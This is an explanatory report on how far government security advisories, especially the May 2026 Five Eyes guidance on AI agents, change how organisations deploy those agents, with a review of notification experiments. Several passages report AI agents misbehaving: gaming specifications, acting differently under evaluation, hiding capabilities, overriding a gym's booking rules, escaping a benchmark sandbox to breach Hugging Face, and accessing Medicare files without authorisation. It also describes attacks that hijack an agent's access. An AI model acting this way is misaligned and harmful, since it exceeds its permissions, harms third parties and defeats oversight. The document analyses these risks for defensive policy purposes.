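# Do official security advisories change how organisations deploy AI systems?

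## What security advisories are and how an effect would be recognised

A security advisory is a public notice from a government body that describes a threat to computer systems, or a weakness in them, and recommends a response. It has no legal force. Most advisories concern faults in ordinary software, but national cyber agencies now also advise organisations on AI. In May 2026, six of them recommended using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that uses tools and takes actions with little step-by-step human approval. It might approve invoices, answer customers' emails or change records in a database.

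Governments have mostly not measured whether such advice changes what organisations do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, examined the American plan for sharing information about cyber threats. It found no outcome measures for the plan's eight initiatives and recommended adding some. According to HSToday's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Needs to Address Information Sharing Performance Measures and Methods*, the White House's cyber office disagreed, saying that the field had no validated measures and would probably need years to develop them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, asks "Will you take action after reading this?" on a feedback form under one of its notices, but the answers can show only what a few volunteers intend to do.

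Better record-keeping would solve only part of the problem. A company that fixes a fault after a warning may have been about to fix it anyway, and an IT supplier may follow the warning on behalf of a company that has never heard of it.

### Advice, notifications and orders

Most advisories deal with vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its setup that an attacker can use to break in or do damage. The usual remedy is a patch, which *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) defines as an update that removes a vulnerability or fixes some other error. Remediation is a wider term that covers patching, changing settings and taking a system offline.

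*From Chaos to Consistency* (Wunder, Aurich and Benenson, 2024) says that an advisory usually contains a list of affected products, details of the flaw and a recommended action. Software makers publish many advisories about their own products, while official advisories cover a wider range. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories*, distinguishes short alerts, meant for a rapid response, from advisories, which give more technical detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry for *alert*, treats "advisory" and "bulletin" as other names for an alert.

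Advisories can be very short, as an Australian notice of 11 August 2026 shows. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate described an incident that ABC News had reported the day before, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Directorate advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and recommended that a person review and approve what agents do.

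Guidance is longer official advice on how to design, buy or run a kind of system, and it has no legal force either. The May 2026 recommendation on agents comes from guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies.

A notification goes to one organisation about a problem in its own systems. Under CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, staff telephone or email the owner of a vulnerable device. They give its make and model, its internet address, how CISA found the flaw and how to fix it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began a similar service in 2026. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) explains that the service also reaches owners who never signed up for warnings.

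Only a binding directive is an order, and for private companies even that is just advice. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued one that requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities by set deadlines. The deadlines depend partly on whether a flaw appears in the KEV catalogue, the official list of flaws that attackers are confirmed to be using. ExecutiveGov reported that the directive replaced two older ones. Under one of these, CISA's *BOD 22-01*, CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not patch in time had to take the equipment off its network.

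These differences matter for AI because the kind of message a government can send depends on the problem. A notification requires somebody outside the organisation to detect the fault. CISA says its scanning service can find only vulnerabilities detectable from outside a network. Such a scan can detect an unpatched server, but not that a finance department has given an AI agent too much access to the payment system. Governments can offer little more than general advice about risks of that kind unless organisations agree to an inspection.

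### From publication to action

For an advisory to have an effect, someone in the organisation must receive it, read it, believe it and judge that it applies to the organisation. They must then get approval to act, often from a manager who controls the budget. Someone must then put the measure in place, and it must stay in force.

Small losses at each of these seven steps compound quickly. If 80% of the organisations that reach each step complete it, only about 21% (0.8 to the seventh power) end up with a lasting measure in place. With 90% at each step, the figure is still only 48%.

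Survey figures exist for parts of this chain. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British technology ministry, DSIT, covered 2,112 businesses. When prompted with the names of government campaigns and guidance, 58% recalled at least one. Of those, 38% reported making at least one change in response, while 46% reported doing nothing. About 22% of all businesses (38% of 58%) therefore say they have acted on official cyber advice of some sort. This figure does not measure the uptake of any one advisory, meaning the share of its intended audience that carries out what it recommends. It probably overstates the response even to official advice in general, because it relies on respondents' own accounts of what they did and why.

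When interviewers did not suggest names, only 1% of businesses mentioned the NCSC as a source of information, while 27% mentioned outside consultants or IT suppliers. For many small firms, then, if anyone reads and believes an advisory, it is someone at another company. A shop whose supplier patches its till system because of an NCSC advisory could truthfully say in a survey that it had never seen an advisory.

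Organisations can doubt a genuine warning because criminals impersonate the agencies that issue them. NCSC New Zealand's *Scammers impersonating the NCSC* (2026) warned of fraudulent callers using the agency's name, explained that the agency does not generally make unsolicited calls, and told people to hang up. CISA's regional staff do make such calls, so a genuine warning in the United States looks just like the fraud in New Zealand. Some of the British organisations that DSIT interviewed were also unsure whether official guidance really came from the government. Some worried about too much guidance, which raises the possibility of warning fatigue, where organisations respond less as warnings multiply.

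It is fairly easy to tell whether an advisory about a software flaw is relevant, because it lists the affected versions and a technician can compare them with the organisation's software inventory, if there is one. Advice on AI agents has no version numbers to compare. Instead, people in the organisation have to judge what counts as "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", and they may be the same people who wanted the agent.

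Organisations can fail to carry out even a direct instruction from a higher authority. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, malicious software that locks files so that attackers can demand payment, reportedly left at least 45 NHS hospital groups unable to use their IT systems. According to Nurse, the National Audit Office concluded that basic security practice, including the patching that NHS Digital had directed, could have prevented the attack or at least reduced its impact.

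The last step matters more for AI than for patching, because a patch normally stays installed while an agent's role can grow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing, gives it broad access from the start and checks its permissions only when it is first deployed. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's excessive access and approves payments without setting off an alarm. This company went against the agencies' advice from the first day by granting such broad access. But a company that began with narrow permissions could end up similarly exposed if staff widened them over time and nobody reviewed the result.

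### When acting is worth the cost

The step at which someone must win a decision has a simple logic. An organisation acts when the reduction in risk times the loss exceeds the cost. Let p be the yearly probability of an incident, as the organisation sees it, r the fraction of that risk which a control would remove, L the loss if the incident happens, and C the yearly cost of the control. The organisation acts when

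r × p × L > C

Suppose a hypothetical company could lose £2 million in an incident, and an available control would halve the risk. The company believes the yearly risk is 1%, so the control is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × £2 million, or £10,000 a year. After reading an advisory, it raises its estimate to 3%, which makes the control worth £30,000 a year. If the control is a patch that costs £15,000 in staff time and downtime, the advisory has made it worth applying.

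Now suppose that the control is to give up an AI agent that brings in £200,000 a year. This would make sense only if the company believed the yearly risk was above 20%, compared with 1.5% for the patch. The company's estimate is still far below 20% after tripling, so it keeps the agent.

Companies usually have options between keeping an agent as it is and scrapping it. If the company could halve the same risk by restricting what the agent can access, at a cost of £20,000 a year in lost convenience, the advisory would change that decision as it changed the decision about the patch. So the example gives no reason to think advice about agents is futile. It does suggest that evidence from patching, where the remedy is cheap, will apply much better to recommendations about permissions and approvals than to recommendations not to use agents for valuable work.

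An official message can work by lowering the cost of acting as well as by changing beliefs about risk. If a notification identifies the exact device and an official helps with the repair, the £15,000 patch might cost £8,000, and the company would install it while still believing that the risk was 1%.

A government can also make inaction more expensive. Suppose a regulator would impose a £2 million penalty on a company that suffered an incident after ignoring a known flaw. The loss doubles to £4 million, and if the company believes the risk is 1%, the control is worth £20,000, which is again enough to justify the patch. Even at a risk of 3%, the control would be worth only £60,000, and the company would keep the agent. Nurse describes how the US Federal Trade Commission made such a threat after a serious flaw was discovered in the widely used Log4j software in 2021. It warned that it would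 pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data, and pointed to Equifax, which had failed to patch a flaw, exposed the data of 147 million consumers and agreed to a $700 million settlement. Nurse expects that such pressure has had some effect but notes that there is little data to test this.

Few managers work through the sum, and L covers only the organisation's own loss, not its customers'. Many have little experience of a serious loss. DSIT found that the median perceived cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and the 95th percentile was only £4,000. Surveys of this size tend to miss rare disasters, so these figures understate the largest losses. Still, a small firm that reads an advisory and does nothing may be right, judging from its own past, that the remedy costs more than the harm.

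### What would have happened anyway

The same arithmetic shows why uptake is a poor measure of an advisory's effect. Suppose the advisory in the £15,000 patch example triples every company's estimate of the risk. A company that started at 2% would have patched without the advisory, and one that started at 0.4% moves to 1.2% and still does not patch. The advisory changes the behaviour only of companies whose estimates it raises past the point where patching is worthwhile, but a count of who patched afterwards also includes companies that would have patched anyway.

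The effect of an advisory is the difference between what organisations did after receiving it and what the same organisations would have done without it, which is called the counterfactual. If 60 of 100 warned organisations act, and 40 would have acted anyway, the effect is 20 percentage points. Attributing all 60 to the advisory would make the effect look three times as large as it is.

Official figures often count the organisations that acted after a warning without estimating how many would have acted anyway. CISA sent 1,754 notifications in 2023 under its ransomware pilot, according to The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*. Some of the owners who fixed those vulnerabilities would have done so during routine maintenance, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many, though it could be a large share. Cyber Essentials,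 a British government-backed scheme, covers five areas of basic technical protection. DSIT found that 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five, while only 17% had heard of the scheme. At least 7% of businesses therefore reported having the controls without having heard of the scheme, though some may have adopted them indirectly through a supplier.

The cleanest way to estimate what organisations would have done without a warning is to warn a randomly chosen group and compare it with the rest. The two groups then differ only by chance and by the warning. Researchers can do this with notifications, which go to one owner at a time, but hardly with a public advisory, which everyone can read at once. The best causal evidence therefore concerns private messages about specific, detectable faults that are mostly easy to fix. Researchers can learn a good deal from it about whether organisations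 read and believe an official message, but much less about whether they would give up something profitable because of one.

Patching records cover far more systems and do not depend on anyone's memory. They can show when organisations fixed a flaw and whether they moved faster after an official listing. It is harder to tell whether the listing caused the faster fixes, because an agency tends to list a flaw when attackers are using it, the manufacturer is urging customers to update and the press is covering the story. Any of these could also explain the change.

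Interviews and surveys are better at finding where an advisory failed to lead to action, such as when it went to an unread mailbox or a manager refused the downtime. They cannot measure the size of an effect, since people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Research on warning fatigue can establish whether people pay less attention as warnings accumulate, but not whether this changes a company's decisions to spend money.

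Official warnings against named products come closer to the AI case, because following them means giving up something the organisation finds useful. But there are few such warnings, and they often coincide with legal bans or political disputes. Data on AI adoption cover the right technology and can show whether use kept growing after agencies issued their advisories, but not how fast it would have grown without them. Simple counts of users also don't distinguish between kinds of use. A company that only lets its agent book meeting rooms and a company that lets its agent pay suppliers each count as one adopter.

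## What governments have advised about deploying AI

Cyber agencies' early guidance on AI covered how to build and run AI systems safely. Britain's NCSC issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. CISA (2024) then joined agencies from Germany, Israel, Japan and elsewhere in an Australian-led publication on using AI systems securely, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. In 2026 the agencies also advised organisations to keep AI agents away from important work.

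### The May 2026 guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, including CISA and the NSA in the United States, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The agencies come from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and addresses both the firms that build agents and the organisations that use them.

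Near the start of their guidance, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They add that an organisation hoping to automate a repetitive process should also consider reducing or dropping it.

They sort the risks into five categories. One is privilege risk, which arises when an agent has more access than its job needs, like a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings. An attacker who takes over such an agent gets all of its access. An employee may also be able to prompt it to do something the employee isn't authorised to do.

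Design and configuration risks come from choices people make during setup. In the agencies' example, a company connects an outside scheduling tool to an agent that handles customer support, and the system checks permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who later compromises the tool can use the old approval to reach customers' accounts and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

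Some risks come from an agent's own behaviour and don't require an attacker. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, which means achieving the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose. It is a simple case of AI misalignment, in which an AI system pursues its task or other goals in ways its developers or users did not intend. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and that some AI systems have shown they can give false information or hide their capabilities. Good behaviour in a trial therefore does not prove that an agent will behave well once deployed.

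Structural risks grow as agents and tools become more connected. A small fault in how agents hand work to one another can make them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, which others accept as true. Accountability risks appear afterwards, when somebody tries to work out what happened. If several agents share responsibility for approving payments and one payment goes wrong, the records may be too scattered for anyone to tell which agent or design choice was at fault.

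To reduce these risks, the agencies list more than 100 practices for the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. About 60 cover deployment and operation, the stages that most concern an organisation that buys an agent. Many are ordinary security measures applied to AI agents. The agencies say each agent should have its own identity, only the access its task requires, and credentials that expire. A person should approve any action that would do serious damage if it were wrong, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should not be able to write to the logs that record their behaviour.

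The list is so long that almost any organisation with a competent IT department could truthfully say it follows some of the guidance, and one that had adopted thirty of the practices could still let an AI agent run its payroll.

### A ceiling or a starting point

The agencies do not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", though they tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

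It is also unclear how long the limit should last. In the introduction, it looks like a ceiling. But the agencies later recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation gradually gives an agent more access and autonomy, and they say that "high stakes" actions should need approval from both several agents and a human. An organisation that kept strictly to low-risk tasks would rarely need that approval rule. In the conclusion, the agencies recommend *beginning* with low-risk tasks and putting containment of risk ahead of efficiency until standards mature. Perhaps the most natural reading is that the limit is a ceiling for now, which organisations may raise as the technology and its safeguards improve. But the agencies give no test for when to raise it, and a manager could cite the same document to support expanding an agent's role next month.

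The announcements differed too. The Australian Signals Directorate's notice of 1 May 2026 told organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. CISA's email bulletin of the same day repeated the advice against broad access but left out the limit on tasks, so subscribers who read only the email would have missed the guidance's most restrictive recommendation. In Britain, a summary on the business site New Business, which appears to reproduce an NCSC blog post, told organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition dated 21 July, keeps the limit and recommends adopting agents "cautiously", replacing the May version's "with security in mind".

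### What following the advice would look like

To find out whether the guidance has had any effect, one would need to know what to look for inside an organisation. The main recommendations translate into signs like these:

| What the agencies advise | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | A list of agents and their tasks, with a risk rating that predates each launch; proposals that managers refused or cut back |
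| Never grant broad access | Permissions that cover only the systems the task requires |
| Give each agent its own identity | Separate accounts and keys, and a register that matches the agents actually running |
| Keep people in charge of high-impact actions | Records of a named person approving each deletion, system reset or large payment beforehand |
| Widen access in stages | Dated changes to permissions, each one after an evaluation |
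| Monitor agents continuously | Logs of decisions and tool use, in a place where agents cannot alter them |
| Control outside tools | An approved list of tools and versions, and a block on everything else |
| Prepare for failure | A tested way to stop an agent and undo its work; an incident plan that covers a hijacked agent |
| Assign responsibility | A written policy that states who owns the risk |

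An auditor could check these signs, and a company that hosts agents for many customers might be able to see some of the permissions. Researchers without such access have to ask organisations what they do, and the answers may be inaccurate.

Some of the signs are also weaker than they look. An approval record shows only that somebody clicked a button. If one manager approves 400 payments in an hour, each gets about nine seconds, and the control gives the company very little protection.

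Organisations might have taken some of these measures without the advice. Restricting access and keeping logs were standard practice long before AI agents, so a company that does both for its agents may be treating them like any other software. A project that managers rejected or shrank after 1 May 2026 would be better evidence that the advice had an effect, since few companies turn down a profitable tool out of habit, but the reason might still have been cost or legal concerns. Refusals are also the hardest item in the table to find, because few companies keep a record of the agents they decided not to build.

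### Later messages about agents

The Australian Signals Directorate has addressed AI deployment several times, usually after an incident. In a notice of 24 July 2026, it described a test of some OpenAI models on a cyber security benchmark, run by OpenAI itself. To get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI was hosting, reached the internet, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. The Directorate noted that OpenAI had deliberately left off some of the usual safeguards.

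It then listed eight measures for organisations, including minimal permissions, human approval of high-impact actions and isolation of agents from other systems. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope", but did not repeat the May guidance that they should use agents only for low-risk tasks. Anyone who had read the May limit as permanent would have found this a noticeably softer message from the guidance's lead author, less than three months later.

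The gym notice of 11 August keeps the strict limit only for individuals. The Australian Signals Directorate treated the incident as a case of misalignment, because the user had not explicitly approved the assistant's methods, and noted that the assistant could not put the other customer back on the waiting list. The page is marked as suitable for everyone from families to government, but it gives different advice to organisations that run online services. The Directorate told them to expect that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses in their services, and to scan their software and authenticate users properly. Because this advice concerns agents from outside the organisation, as the assistant was to the gym, a gym owner could follow it fully without changing how the gym itself uses AI.

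The Directorate has also issued an alert about misalignment, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, which it describes as offering mitigation advice and guidance on secure AI practices. The title refers to a type of behaviour rather than a particular product, which is unusual for an alert. The Directorate announced separate guidance, in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, on the software around a model that connects it to tools and controls what it can do. An organisation often has more control over this harness than over the model inside it, so a buyer of AI could act on the advice.

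### Warnings about attackers who use AI

Much of what agencies published about AI in 2026 was not about deploying it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), published on 22 June, is about attackers. The agencies warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so an organisation's assumptions about risk can go out of date within months. They told leaders to strengthen basic security practices and reduce their exposure.

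Two weeks later the Australian Signals Directorate, in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), told governments, critical infrastructure providers and large enterprises that attackers may now develop a working exploit within hours. It recommended, among other things, making a named executive accountable for the risk. New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) gave similar advice in *Frontier AI*, a short sheet on configuring systems securely, fixing vulnerabilities and replacing equipment that can no longer meet security standards. In October The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026) reported that the Directorate had issued more than 4,400 warnings of all kinds in the past year, 80% more than the year before.

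An organisation could comply with every one of these recommendations without owning any AI, which complicates measuring uptake. Suppose 40% of companies in a survey say they have acted on government advice about AI. If most of them only patched their servers faster because of the Five Eyes statement, the survey would not show whether they had restricted their agents.

The guidance for company boards covers both defence against attackers and AI purchases. The Directorate wrote it with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) and released it on 6 August 2026. Gliddon (2026) reported in *ASD issues boards with frontier AI cybersecurity guidance* that the immediate priorities are to secure the systems that attackers can reach and to reduce software vulnerabilities, followed by replacing old systems and tightening control of access. The AICD also highlights questions about the AI that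 a company buys, such as whether the board understands who owns its suppliers and whether it relies on them without enough oversight. iTnews led its coverage with that point in *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. A board that took it seriously might change vendors but still give the new vendor's agent as much access as the old one had.

### Urging adoption while urging caution

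The agencies that recommend restraint with agents also want organisations to use AI to defend themselves, and they have sometimes given both kinds of advice at almost the same time. On 30 April 2026, the day before the guidance on agents came out, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended using AI for defence "where appropriate", for example to find vulnerabilities in software before its release. On 27 May it published *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) for heads of security and other senior security leaders. In the introduction, it warned that organisations which do not re-evaluate and improve their defences will remain vulnerable to attackers with AI.

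In its July notice about OpenAI's test, the Directorate called agents a potential "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, then listed the precautions on the same page. In a September speech, its director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, called on organisations to embrace AI as a defensive tool, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). She also said that Australia had no formal early warning system for threats from AI, although it has one for other cyber threats.

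These positions are partly compatible, because the May guidance covers agents, which take actions, while much defensive AI only gives advice. For example, a model that sorts security alerts so an analyst can read the worst ones first takes no action by itself. Most of the Directorate's examples of defensive use are of this kind, covering analysis, prioritisation and help with decisions.

The May guidance is harder to follow when a company wants AI to defend its systems. Security work is rarely "non-sensitive", since a list of a company's unpatched systems would help an intruder. It often isn't low-risk either, because an agent must be able to change many machines in order to apply patches or cut off an infected computer. To illustrate a behaviour risk, the agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks it to apply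 a patch to every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. On a strict reading of the guidance, no organisation should have given an agent that job with such broad permission.

Human approval would stop the deletion, but it takes time, and the agencies' warnings about attackers are largely about speed. If an attacker can exploit a new flaw within hours, a company also takes a risk by waiting until Monday morning for a manager to approve the patch. The agencies tell organisations to put safety ahead of efficiency when using agents, but in defence a faster response may itself improve safety. The guidance gives little help in choosing between human approval and a faster response.

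Australia's Department of Home Affairs said in an advisory that government bodies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). The reasoning, according to GovTech Review's *Getting the basics right* (2026), is that powerful AI makes known vulnerabilities and old systems more dangerous, so the most useful response is to deal with those. This advice is more consistent with the May guidance than a general call to embrace AI, although it concerns only the most capable models.

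The mixed message makes the effect of the advice harder to measure. A bank that installs a security agent and a bank that refuses one could both cite the Australian Signals Directorate. Growth in the use of agents after May 2026 would therefore not prove that organisations had ignored their governments, because some of it might be a response to official encouragement.

### Which messages bind anyone

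No private company has to follow the May guidance. The agencies describe it as general material, tell readers to seek independent professional advice in important matters, and accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it.

Under Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the head of the Department of Home Affairs can issue directions that government bodies must obey. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists nine between April 2023 and February 2026. One requires departments to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. None is about AI agents.

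The Australian government issued a further direction after an attack by an AI agent, but again did not cover its own use of agents. The direction dealt instead with old systems that outside agents might break into. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Jones (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*, reported that OpenAI told the authorities only on 10 September, and that according to the prime minister the agent accessed no personal information. Home Affairs then issued a mandatory direction, according to a news item beside GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The direction ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*,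 2026) within six months (iTnews, *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*).

The Australian rules closest to the May guidance are in the government's Information Security Manual. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* reports that the manual's December 2025 edition introduced policies on the use of general-purpose AI, fine-grained permissions and limits on resources. A requirement that boards or executive committees ensure their AI is secure and controllable followed in March 2026. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that Home Affairs has told Commonwealth bodies to prioritise compliance with the manual. Federal departments are therefore under pressure to restrict what their AI systems can access, while private companies can treat the manual as advice unless a contract or another rule requires them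 to comply.

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise AI companies that breach mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to criminal law, including a possible offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. The announced measures mostly apply to companies that make AI, and none is aimed at businesses that buy an agent and give it too much access.

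## Experiments on telling organisations about security problems

The May guidance on AI agents does not bind private companies, so its effect depends on organisations choosing to act on it. Researchers have tested how often organisations act on voluntary warnings, mostly by writing to some owners of websites with security problems and not to others.

### How a notification experiment works

Researchers scan many websites for a fault that software can detect from outside. They collect the owners' contact details and randomly divide the owners into groups. The control group gets no message, while the other groups get messages that differ in, for example, their wording or whether they come by email or post. The researchers then rescan the sites for several weeks and compare how many in each group have been fixed, so they don't have to rely on what owners say they did.

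Notification experiments need a control group because faults can disappear for other reasons. In late 2021, Utz, Michels and colleagues emailed the owners of websites with security or privacy faults, as they report in *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*. Some of these sites let other companies place tracking cookies on visitors' computers without proper consent. Less than two weeks after the first emails, the number of sites with cookie faults fell steeply because a cookie from Twitter's servers vanished from many sites at once, apparently because Twitter had updated its platform. Sites whose owners had received no email improved as well, and without that comparison the researchers could easily have credited their emails.

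### A missing privacy setting

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, studied German sites that used Google Analytics, a service that shows owners how visitors use their site. Google offered a setting that shortens each visitor's internet address before storing it. German regulators and a Dresden court interpreted the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as requiring this setting. The researchers scanned about 1.3 million sites and found the setting missing on 12.7% of them.

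The researchers chose this fault because owners had no reason to leave it unfixed. Turning the setting on is easy and, unlike a software update, doesn't risk breaking anything else. They copied postal and email addresses by hand from the sites, almost all of which must publish them under German law. They excluded public bodies, which the GDPR's fines don't cover, and ended up with 4,754 sites belonging to 4,594 owners.

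The experiment varied three things. Owners got either an email or a letter, which came from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. The message described the missing setting as bad for visitors' privacy, as a breach of the GDPR, or as a breach that could bring a fine of up to 4% of annual turnover. This made 18 combinations, with about 145 owners in each email group and 290 in each letter group. The control group had 585 owners. Every message also pointed to an online tool for checking the setting, without revealing that the researchers ran it.

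The first messages went out in July 2019. When reminders went out a month later, 41.2% of notified owners had fixed the fault, compared with 7% of the control group. After two months the figures were 56.6% and 9.2%, an effect of about 47 percentage points. About one in six of the fixes by notified owners would therefore have happened without a message.

The table gives the share of each group that had fixed the setting after two months. Asterisks mark two groups that got the wrong reminder.

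| Medium and sender | Privacy | GDPR | GDPR and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, private citizen | 36.5% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Email, computer scientists | 33.9% | 53.0% | 60.7% |
| Email, law group | 44.4% | 46.9% | 64.6% |
| Letter, private citizen | 47.1% | 67.0% | 69.1% |
| Letter, computer scientists | 44.2% | 60.2% | 64.6% |
| Letter, law group | 55.3%* | 58.7%* | 76.3% |

The message's framing made the biggest difference. Across all senders and both media, 45.3% of owners acted on the privacy message, 58.1% on the one that cited the GDPR and 66.3% on the one that also mentioned fines. By medium, 60.3% of owners acted after a letter and 49.1% after an email. The sender mattered least: 59.7% acted when contacted by the law group, 56.1% by the citizen and 54% by the computer scientists. Only the gap between the two university groups was statistically significant. The law group had the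 highest rate overall, but the lowest of the three senders when the message cited the GDPR without mentioning a fine.

The rate ranged from 33.9% for the computer scientists' emails about privacy to 76.3% for the law group's letters about fines. Citing the law and the fine in the computer scientists' email raises the rate to 60.7%, sending that text as a letter raises it to 64.6%, and using the law group's letterhead raises it to 76.3%. In this order, the change of wording, which costs nothing, accounts for 27 of the 42 percentage points gained. The contribution of each step would differ somewhat in another order, and the email figures have a margin of error of about 8 points.

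By mistake, every reminder letter from the law group mentioned fines, even when the first letter had mentioned only privacy or the GDPR. This does not affect the 76.3% figure, since that group was due to read about fines anyway, and the main differences were already visible before the reminders. Among owners who had ignored the law group's first letter, 45% of those who had read about fines from the start acted after the reminder, compared with only about 30% of those for whom the threat was new. This is surprising, because one would expect people who have already ignored a threat to be harder to persuade. Maass and colleagues suggest that some owners recognised the letterhead and acted on their memory of the first letter.

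Reminders probably helped. In the weeks after them, 29.7% of the remaining notified owners fixed the setting, compared with 2.4% of the remaining controls. But the researchers reminded everyone they could still reach who had not acted, so it is impossible to say how many would have responded late to the first message. Earlier experiments found that reminders had little or no effect.

In a survey of 477 owners, respondents found the private citizen's messages the least trustworthy, yet these worked about as well as the computer scientists' messages. Recipients may have feared that a stranger who posted a letter about a legal breach was about to sue. That fear would have some basis, since German competition law lets a company's rivals send formal warnings and charge for them. The researchers had no data to test this explanation.

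Of the owners who fixed the fault, 36% did so by removing Google Analytics altogether. This is weak evidence that organisations would follow advice to give up a technology they use, because many of these owners made no use of its data. In the survey, 19.5% of respondents had not known that their site used Google Analytics, and others said they had not looked at the data for years.

These were close to ideal conditions for a warning. Each message described a real fault on the recipient's own site, the repair was simple, and the researchers answered owners' questions. Seven months later, only 3.5% of the sites that had fixed the setting had the fault again. Even under these conditions, about a quarter of the owners who got the most effective letter had not acted after two months.

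### Hacked websites and a government sender

*I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a harder problem and a more official sender. Attackers had broken into German websites and planted redirects that could send visitors from search engines to a fake pharmacy or casino. Owners who typed in the address saw nothing wrong.

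Between April 2022 and November 2023, 581 owners received emails about the hack. Germany's federal CERT, the government team that handles security incidents and issues warnings, sent 212 of them. Two hosting companies, IONOS and GoDaddy, sent 163 to their own customers, and a university sent 206. Another 205 owners received no email. Each sender used three versions of the message. One was neutral, one warned that the hosting company might block the site or take other action, and one warned of damage to the site's reputation. Owners who had not responded after two weeks got a reminder.

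After eight weeks, 58% of the notified sites were still hacked, but the emails had shortened the average hack. It lasted 51.6 days in the control group, compared with 39.6 days when a hosting company sent the email, 39.8 days when the university did and 41.9 days when the CERT did. These averages understate the true durations because the researchers stopped counting after 56 days. They cover the 467 sites whose status was clear throughout.

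Neither the sender (the government or a university) nor the wording of the email made a statistically significant difference to how quickly hacks were fixed. The average time was 42.6 days with the neutral wording, 40.1 with the technical warning and 39 with the one about reputation.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, the researchers randomised only the wording of the warnings. The hosting companies wrote to their own customers, and the researchers divided the other sites among the CERT, the university and the control group partly by judgement. For example, they always warned schools, hospitals, doctors and lawyers. If such owners respond unusually well or badly, the comparison with the control group is biased. Second, the researchers had calculated that they needed 400 sites to test sender and wording together, but that test used only 334 because it left out the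 control group.

The researchers then telephoned owners whose sites were still hacked. They reached 210, and 42 agreed to an interview. Of the other 168, 75 said they were not aware of any email. Of the 42 interviewed, 28 had received and read the message. The other 14 had either not received it or could not remember it, and thought it had probably got lost among their daily spam. The reminder's subject line was "Reminder: Important information on your website" followed by the site's address, and one interviewee said that subject lines with the word "important" usually meant the opposite.

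Recipients often read the email without fixing the problem. Eleven interviewees took it for spam, and nine did not think the hack deserved immediate attention. One of the nine ran a web agency that was too busy to look after its own site. Another thought that paying a programmer to spend three days searching for the fault would cost more than building a new website. Eleven thought they had already solved the problem, and a few had looked for it without success.

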